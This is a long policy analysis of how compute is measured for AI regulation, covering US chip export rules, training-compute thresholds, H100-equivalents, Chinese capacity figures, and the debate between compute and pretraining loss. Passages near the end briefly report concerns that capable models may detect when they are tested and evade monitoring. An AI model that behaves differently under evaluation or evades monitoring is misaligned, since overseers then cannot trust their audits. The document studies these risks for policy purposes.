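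The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. Shipments from all sellers counted towards this limit. A corporate group generally had a single limit, assigned to its ultimate parent, so it couldn't get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and a seller had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not use the exception.

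The allowance was part of the January 2025 rule on AI diffusion, which treated model weights separately. For most countries outside the group of close allies, the rule also set a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders under the allowance didn't count towards the limit. In November 2026 the government formally removed most of the rule. An investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), lists the national limits and the yearly allowance among the deleted provisions.

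The January 2026 policy on China still limits the total TPP an exporter can ship. The exporter must state the chip's TPP and show that the total it sends to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. The cap applies to each product separately, so counting chips would give the same answer. If a company had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 100,000 to China and Macau. Applications to export whole computers still require an older measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile.

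The newest total applies to remote access. For years, American controls covered selling a chip to a Chinese company but not renting it the same chip in a data centre in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that position from 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, China or another arms-embargoed country.

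Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 16 bits, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the 10^20 FLOP/s that the 2023 executive order set as its reporting threshold for clusters. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau also counts "linked" data centres together if their operator runs them as a unified whole. Two linked sites, each with 400 H100s rented to Chinese customers, would total 12.7 million TPP and exceed the threshold, though each site alone would be well below it. Operators might respond by keeping the chips for Chinese customers in small, separate facilities. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether they need to separate that capacity.

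The rule applies to later changes of use as well as to new sales. A data centre that already provided more than 12 million TPP to such customers has 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, because the bureau considers them a smaller security threat. A regulator can't tell from a TPP total whether the chips run a recommender system or train a frontier model, so the exception depends on other evidence about the customer's work.

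The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. After an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence", the bureau now calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, but it identifies them by the same entry.

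### Checking a chip's rating

Anyone with a chip's data sheet can calculate its TPP, whereas measuring training compute requires records that only the developer may have. An inspector can also test the chip. Under the January 2026 policy, an independent American laboratory must check every shipment to China before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may choose a representative sample from each batch to confirm that the TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared. It must have no financial interest in the sale apart from its testing fee.

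Testing a sample works because chips of the same model are nearly identical. But a speed test shows only what a chip does in its current configuration. Nvidia made the H20 by switching off parts of an H100, so a laboratory also needs to check whether a buyer could switch those parts back on.

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, find it harder to classify a chip because they may know the size of a die without knowing how fast the finished chip will be, and a customer could lie about its speed. The bureau therefore tells foundries to presume that advanced logic chips fall under paragraph a. They can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved or authorised designer, or in some cases by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the number by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its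 process can fit in a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 280-square-millimetre die has at most 28 billion transistors, which is below the limit, while the A100 has about 54 billion. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries where the advanced chips need a licence.

Transistor count is a worse measure of performance than TPP because a phone processor can have many transistors but be of little use for AI training. But a foundry can estimate transistor count without trusting the customer.

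### What TPP leaves out

Seven H20s together have more TPP than one H100 and over eight times its memory bandwidth, yet none of them meets the levels in paragraphs a and b. The density test prevents a maker from dividing a fast chip into very small ones, but it doesn't limit how many weaker chips a buyer can collect. The totals for buyers and data centres were intended to fill this gap, but regulators can enforce them only by tracking customers and locations as well as products.

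TPP also measures theoretical peak performance, so two chips with the same rating can train a model at quite different speeds if one has slower memory, slower links or poorer software. The H20 shows that a single number can miss a valuable use of a chip. Adding more criteria helps only if regulators combine them sensibly. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, so a maker could avoid the requirement by reducing either one. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for easier treatment only if it stays below both of the rule's limits.

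Companies have designed products for every published version of the entry. The A800 had slower links, the H20 had less than 99% of the TPP needed for the middle tier, and the 4090D had about 98% of the main level. This was legal, and thresholds exist partly so that companies know what they may sell. It becomes a problem for the regulator when the permitted chip is nearly as useful as the forbidden one. The requirement that a chip already be on sale in the United States is a sensible precaution, because a new product designed to fit just beneath the 2026 limits would not qualify. Both the H200 and the MI325X existed before the bureau set those limits.

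A fixed threshold also does not identify the frontier for long. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 was a leading chip in 2020. By 2026, the B200 had more than seven times that TPP, yet the A100 was still in the strictest paragraph. Covering older chips may suit an export control, because large numbers of them are still useful, but a government that wanted to identify only the latest hardware would have to keep raising the threshold.

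### Other governments

America's allies have mostly controlled the machines that make advanced chips. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted exports of some lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, and Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. Neither step required defining an AI chip by its TPP. The European Union's plans for AI "gigafactories" describe sites with around 100,000 of the most advanced chips, but don't specify how powerful each chip must be.

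In practice, the American definition applies in many of these countries. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide reach for advanced chips. A Taiwanese foundry therefore has to calculate a chip's TPP under 3A090 even if neither the designer nor the customer is American. Malaysia adopted the category more directly in July 2025, when it began to require permits and 30 days' notice for exports and transfers of high-performance AI chips of American origin, so its rule would not cover an equally powerful Chinese chip.

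China rejects the controls but has not proposed a rival formula. Its commerce ministry has repeatedly accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. The dispute sharpened in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law. The bureau argued that the chips met the 3A090 levels and had probably been made with American technology without permission. The commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company could therefore be unable to satisfy both governments even if they agreed on an Ascend chip's speed.

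Beijing has also discouraged purchases of chips that Washington permits. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By January 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 as well (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China's reasons for accepting or rejecting a chip concern security and dependence on a foreign supplier more than performance.

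China's own export controls defined advanced chips by manufacturing process. In October 2025, China announced that it would review rare-earth exports case by case if they were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. It suspended the measure for a year the following month. The American presumption for foundries starts at almost the same threshold, the "16/14 nanometer node".

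## Converting chip performance into training compute

An export-control office knows how fast a company's chips are, but the officials who apply the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 need to know how many operations went into training a model. Converting speed into operations requires the number format, running time and utilisation, none of which are included in a chip's export rating. The same difficulty would arise in a treaty, since negotiators could write a compute limit in FLOP, FLOP/s or TPP (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

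### One cluster in two number formats

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. In a 16-bit format, each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the hardware-based formula gives:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

Peak speed is twice as high in FP8, so the same chips perform 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP in the same month. The 16-bit total is 3% above the European threshold, and the FP8 total is about double it. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the company could honestly report the 16-bit run as slightly below the threshold, but not the FP8 run.

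The cluster's TPP is about 158 million in both cases, because TPP takes bit length into account and training-compute rules don't.

The example assumes that all the chips work on one model for the whole month and that every operation counts towards its total. It also assumes equal utilisation in both formats, which is less certain. FP8 doubles the speed of the arithmetic but not of the links between chips, so the chips may spend more of their time waiting. If utilisation fell to 30% in FP8, the total would be 1.54 × 10^25, and at 20% it would equal the 16-bit total.

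The company might also use the extra speed to finish sooner. If it trained the same model on the same data, the training compute would be 1.03 × 10^25 operations in either format, but the FP8 run would take 15 days instead of 30. A regulator who saw only chip-hours might think the FP8 run was half as large.

### How long a cluster needs

The table shows how long a cluster at Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take to reach the European and American model thresholds. It gives the same calculation for the 10,000 H100s and for a data centre at the 12 million TPP limit that the November 2026 export rule sets for supplying Chinese companies.

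| Cluster | 10^25 at peak speed | 10^25 at 40% | 10^26 at peak speed | 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | 12 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100s, 16-bit | 12 days | 29 days | 117 days | 293 days |
| 10,000 H100s, FP8 | 6 days | 15 days | 59 days | 146 days |
| 12 million TPP, 16-bit | 154 days | 386 days | 4.2 years | 10.6 years |
| 12 million TPP, FP8 | 77 days | 193 days | 2.1 years | 5.3 years |

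The order's two thresholds are consistent with each other if a training run lasts about a month. They are not consistent with the European threshold, because 10,000 H100s reach only a tenth of the order's reporting speed at 16 bits but can still pass 10^25 operations in a month. Even a data centre just below the export rule's limit could train a model above the European threshold in a little over six months using FP8.

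Executive Order 14110 didn't specify a number format for its cluster threshold, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out, and neither did the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the wording quoted by Mayer Brown (2024). A cluster of 60,000 H100s performs 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10^20 in FP8, so its owner could have used the 16-bit figure to argue that it was below the threshold of 10^20. Few companies would have faced this problem, since the department thought that no more than 15 exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters.

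The cluster threshold that matches 10^25 FLOP depends on how long a government expects training to last. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a 30-day run needs about 9,750 H100s and a 90-day run about 3,250. To cover every cluster that could reach 10^25 FLOP within a year, even in FP8 at peak speed, the government would have to set the threshold at about 160 H100s, or 20 servers with eight chips each. That threshold would also cover many small data centres that never train a large model.

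### What H100-equivalents measure

Analysts often express a mixed collection of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The definition of an H100-equivalent has varied. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), used 16-bit speeds, while the current definition uses 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI says the choice usually makes little difference, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. But a chip that performed 600 trillion operations per second in both formats would count as 0.6 of an H100 under the 2024 definition and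 0.3 under the current one.

Even the number of chips can be unclear. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million of its Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI treats this as three million packages, because Huang was counting dies and each package contains two.

H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips. The H200 and H800 each count as one H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and the H800's links are less than half as fast. The H20 counts as only 0.15. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, which would come to 150,000 H100-equivalents but have as much memory bandwidth as nearly 1.2 million standard H100s.

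This matters most for inference. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) considered processing performance most relevant to training but also "a strong proxy for inference compute". Later evidence suggests processing performance and inference capacity can diverge considerably. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Because reinforcement learning relies on inference, a fleet's value for training can also change without a matching change in its H100-equivalents.

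Connections between chips matter most for a single large training run. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, with 2 million H100-equivalents each. Nvidiana has about 300,000 of the latest chips, tightly connected in a few data centres where tens of thousands can work on one model. Huaweiopolis has few top chips and reaches the same total with a huge number of weaker ones. The two countries might be able to run similar numbers of small, independent jobs, but Nvidiana could much more easily train one very large model.

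### TPUs, Trainium and Ascend

Differences in software and chip design also affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium chips have historically been better for inference than for research training. Researchers often change a model's design between experiments, and the chips' software did not support enough of the operations they needed. Chen and Patel found the latest version much better, though still far less mature than Nvidia's software. Anthropic already runs its models on Trainium to serve customers and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

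There is little public evidence on how fast different chips train large models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Some developers have also trained a single model on more than one kind of chip. Amazon trained Nova Pro on Trainium and Nvidia hardware, and Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's. An outsider who knows only that a company owns TPUs, Trainium or Ascend chips therefore has little basis for choosing a utilisation figure.

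This uncertainty also affects comparisons of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If utilisation were 40% at Colossus 2 and 30% at Horinger, Horinger would do about 5% as much work. If the utilisation figures were swapped, it would do about 9% as much.

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that comparing the FLOP/s of very different chip designs means comparing "different units of work", because some designs do more computation for each piece of data they fetch. This is a good reason not to rank chips by peak speed alone. Operations can still be counted consistently, since an addition or multiplication counts once on any chip, but these design differences make the count harder to estimate from the hardware.

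### Weighting unlike chips

Under Dean and Larsen's disclosure proposal, each AI company would weight its jobs by "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" and publish the conversion ratios for its auditor to check. Their example log lists hours on H100s, GB200s, TPU v7s and Trainium2s.

The ratios could determine whether a company complied with a limit. Suppose it uses 100,000 H100s for research that makes its models more capable and 200,000 H20s to serve customers, all for the same number of hours. Weighted by peak speed, the H20s count as 30,000 H100s, and research accounts for 77% of the total. Weighted by memory bandwidth, they count as about 239,000, and research accounts for 30%. Neither weighting is plainly wrong, because peak speed is the better guide to large-scale pretraining and memory bandwidth often matters more for serving customers. But a company that could choose its own ratios would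 have a strong reason to choose the ones based on memory bandwidth. Readers could recalculate the shares if the company published both its ratios and its hours on each type of chip.

Shared computing centres face a similar problem when they divide machine time among researchers. Harvard's research computing centre used to weight chips by their performance in 64-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia now gives that format less priority. Edmon (2026) describes the replacement, which takes each chip's highest theoretical speed in any category and converts it to a 64-bit equivalent. Like TPP, this rates each chip by its best format. It can work well for dividing machine time, but it doesn't measure how many operations a job performed.

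For a limit on a company's research, fixed ratios agreed in advance would probably work better than ratios adjusted for each job. Fixed ratios would be less accurate for some tasks, but a company couldn't lower its reported share by changing them after seeing the result.

### China's "intelligent computing power"

Chinese officials publish a national total for "intelligent computing power" (智能算力), the computing capacity meant for AI, measured in EFLOPS (10^18 floating-point operations per second). The total was 2,185 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision (FP16) at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to a Xinhua report published by the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026).

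Officials and the press often give the number without its format. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Increasing that figure by 177% gives 2,183, so the earlier total was almost certainly in FP16 too. China Daily (2026) reported 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 and defined the unit as a quintillion operations per second, without mentioning bits.

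A foreign reader who guessed the wrong format could badly misjudge the total. The table converts 2,185 EFLOPS into H100s under four assumptions.

| Assumed format | H100 speed, trillions per second | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 989 | 2.2 million |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 1.1 million |
| FP8, with Nvidia's doubled figure for sparsity | 3,958 | 550,000 |
| FP32, on general-purpose circuits | 66.9 | 33 million |

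The first row uses the format given in the Chinese source, but it still assumes that the data centres reported dense speeds. If they all reported speeds doubled for sparsity, the true total would be half as large.

The number format also affects China's apparent share of world capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. China's 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s in FP16, or 11% of that total. Epoch AI's unit is based on 8-bit operations, and reading the Chinese figure the same way would give only 5%. The 11% is also rough, because Epoch AI adds up estimated chip shipments without deducting retired chips, while the ministry reports capacity in China.

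Other comparisons count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its database and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. It used 16-bit speeds and assigned each machine to the country where it is located, although companies elsewhere can rent many of them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one. The estimates are 18 months apart, so the difference may reflect new construction, a different scope or both.

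European figures need similar care because scientific supercomputing, a traditional strength of Germany and Britain, has long relied on 64-bit arithmetic. A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second at 64 bits needs far more hardware than a Chinese AI centre that performs the same number in FP16, though both could be called "exascale" in a headline.

Chinese sources also distinguish capacity from use. CAICT, a state research institute, reports in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varies widely between AI computing centres, and that those led by local governments or state-owned platforms, in particular, could be more useful. It says that pretraining large foundation models requires a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips with a speed measured in EFLOPS, while much smaller centres can handle fine-tuning and inference. In FP16, the cluster of 10,000 H100s would be rated at 9.9 EFLOPS and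 a cluster of 10,000 H20s at only 1.5. At 40% utilisation, the H20 cluster would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month.

The Shantou Municipal Government's *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, a Chinese government task list for 2026, calls for developers to build a system that can train stably on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days, with "effective training time" of at least 95%. This resembles the main example, but effective training time normally means the share of the period in which training makes progress, not utilisation. If the chips reached 40% of peak speed during 95% of the month, their utilisation over the whole month would be 38%. Treating the 95% as utilisation would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 2.5.

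### Upper limits and actual totals

A regulator can safely use a chip's rating to calculate the most computation the chip could have performed. In any number format, a chip's speed can't exceed its TPP divided by the format's bit length, because TPP is based on the format that gives the highest result. The 10,000 H100s could therefore perform at most 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, running in FP8 at full utilisation, so the company couldn't have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on that cluster in that month. For a newer chip with 4-bit circuits, the regulator would have to assume 4-bit operations, which would raise the limit.

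This limit applies to the cluster, not necessarily to a model. The company may have done part of the training elsewhere, or generated synthetic data on rented machines. A limit for a company must include every chip it can use, and a limit for a country must include chips that the government doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner.

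The same records are not a reliable basis for calculating what the cluster actually trained. The 10,000 H100s might have trained one model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, five models at 4 × 10^24 each, or none. The totals for leading developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* also combine research, training and inference. Even if a regulator knew that all the chips had been training one model, the estimate would range from 5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on utilisation (20–60%) and which of two number formats was used. The European threshold falls within that range.

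A declared figure for training compute also implies a minimum amount of hardware, if the length of the run is known. Suppose a country declares that its only large cluster has 5,000 H100s, and one of its companies says it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. At peak speed in FP8, those chips could have performed only 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Either the company's figures are wrong or it used other machines, and a foreign government could ask which is true without seeing the model or the training data.

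## Whether training compute identifies the most capable models, and where to set the line

Even a perfectly measured total helps a regulator only if it picks out the right models. The argument that it does so comes largely from Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper, and it has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. More capable models pose more risk.
3. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before releasing it, and even before training it.
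4. Few developers train models that large.

If all four hold, a government can use a compute threshold to find the riskiest models early and leave nearly everyone else alone. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve only as a first filter. Such a filter can catch some weak models, since later tests will clear them, but any strong model it misses will go untested. Models below the threshold therefore have to be too weak to worry about, even if compute doesn't rank models correctly.

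### Compute and capability

When developers train the same kind of model in the same way, but with more parameters and data, it gets better at predicting text by an amount they can forecast from small trial runs. This is the basis for linking compute to capability. The link holds well for one method at a given time, but is much weaker across different methods.

GPT-4.5 was one of only three models that CSIS found above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's public data in May 2026. OpenAI's o3 was not among them. Yet *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. o3's training compute may be higher than outsiders think, but a regulator working from public estimates would have put the weaker model in the top class and left out the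 stronger one.

Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

The operations used for reinforcement learning count towards the total that is compared with a compute threshold, but a modest amount of compute at this stage can bring a large gain. DeepSeek used an estimated 20% of R1's training compute after pretraining, which added 25% to the compute used up to that point. If o1's reinforcement learning took a similar share, a gain of more than 15 points on the index came with an increase in compute smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

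Progress also sped up around the time developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Training compute had been growing steadily since 2010, by about fourfold a year, and that alone gives no reason to expect a sudden acceleration.

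Inference also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a training total leaves out the compute used to run the model. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems if it can write more. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 500-token reply takes about 10^14 FLOP and a reply with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. A user who pays for the longer reply has a more capable system, even though the training total is the same.

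A company could therefore train a smaller model and use more compute on each answer. If it gave a million of the long answers a day, it would use about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year on them, none of which would count toward a training compute threshold. Regulators can partly correct for this by testing models with ample inference compute, but they first need to know which models to test.

### Anthropic's disclosure

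Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier of capabilities, so models below the thresholds can be among the most capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in an article that day, adding that many of the models had used "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN. McCandlish attributes the low totals largely to better training algorithms, which get more capability out of each operation.

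This is a serious problem for a threshold of 10^26, because frontier models are being trained with less compute than that. California's law, for instance, would not require a release report for most of the year's new Claude models.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and, apart from saying that reinforcement learning was included, did not explain how the compute was counted. If Anthropic left out the compute it used to generate private synthetic data, some totals would be higher under the European Commission's rules. Anthropic also has an interest in the disclosed figure, since it supports the company's proposal for a threshold of 10^25.

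"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. Such guesses have been unreliable. Nesov had earlier put the first training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26, but lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

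Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is at least ten times the compute of most of the 2026 Claude models. His figure is compatible with the disclosure if he meant only the very largest training runs. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is already close to half his figure, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But 10^27 looks much too high as an estimate of the compute needed to build a frontier model in 2026.

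### Risk, timing and the number of developers

It is reasonable to assume that more capable models generally pose more risk. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives one reason in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He expects that as models improve, they will become better at detecting when they are being tested, and the main ways of auditing their behavior will work less well.

Risk also depends on what a model can do and how its developer trained it. The 2023 American order set a much lower threshold for biological models because of concern about specific abilities. Kaplan believes that heavy reinforcement learning makes models more likely to behave in ways their developers don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's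 *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two models with the same total training compute and the same benchmark scores could therefore differ in safety.

The premise that has held up best is that developers know a model's total training compute in advance. A developer has to book its chips before it trains, whereas it learns the model's benchmark results only afterwards. Even so, training has become less of a single event. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue to pretrain their existing models, in which case a total can rise slowly over many months and pass a threshold without a large new run that would make this obvious. Outsiders also know much less about these totals than developers do, as the surprise over Anthropic's figures showed.

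Whether only a few developers reach the threshold depends on where it is set. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might have been above it. In May 2026, only three were publicly known to be above 10^26. Secrecy probably makes such counts too low, though estimates as inflated as those for Claude would raise them.

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much. So a threshold of 10^26 covers few developers but misses some frontier models, while lowering it to 10^25 includes those models along with many far less capable ones.

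### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed tracking pretraining loss instead of relying on compute. To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions:

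loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of log(probability given to each correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that a good predictor is also a good compressor of text, and that training a good predictor produces intelligence that most later development only harnesses.

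Pachocki suggests that companies agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go past each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. He expects new and transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

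Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, even if the number of operations stays the same. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old pace and less than seven weeks at the new one. A regulator who counted only operations could miss such an acceleration if it came from better methods.

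But OpenAI's data also show that the measure leaves out a lot. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

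Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first was that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores below o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later training can add a great deal.

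He also argues that companies could evade the limit at almost no cost by changing their training to raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. For example, a developer could presumably move some of the computer code in its training data from pretraining to a later stage. The base model would then do badly on a test made of code, but the finished model would still have learned it. Evading a compute threshold is harder because the operations have to run on chips, although a developer can try to label them as something that doesn't count.

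Kaplan also worries that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier way to make models more capable. A compute threshold that counts both stages doesn't create that incentive.

Loss is also difficult to compare across companies. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the other uses 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 0.69. On OpenAI's scale, the second would seem to have reached the window in which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still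 need to use the same test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

| Measure | Reflects better algorithms? | Reflects reinforcement learning? | Available before training? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Only the operations used, not the ability gained | Yes, roughly | Partly, from chip records |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, for pretraining | No | As a forecast | With access to the base model and a shared test text |
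| Capability score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for released models, with access for others |

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results for unreleased models. Capability scores have their own margin of error. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator could not have said with confidence whether it was above a limit of 155. Capability scores also come late, because a company has already built the model and may be using it internally by the time anyone can test it. Compute is still the only one of these measures that a regulator can use before training starts without first seeing the company's research.

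### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In 2025, before Anthropic's disclosure, the JRC study by Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, on the grounds that 10^25 catches too many models. If the Commission followed that advice now, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would escape the presumption of systemic risk. Based on public estimates, so would every model from Europe and China that Epoch AI had placed above 10^25. The Commission could still designate the most capable ones individually, but it would have to find them and make the case itself.

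By contrast, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Governments could block dangerous deployments, and penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

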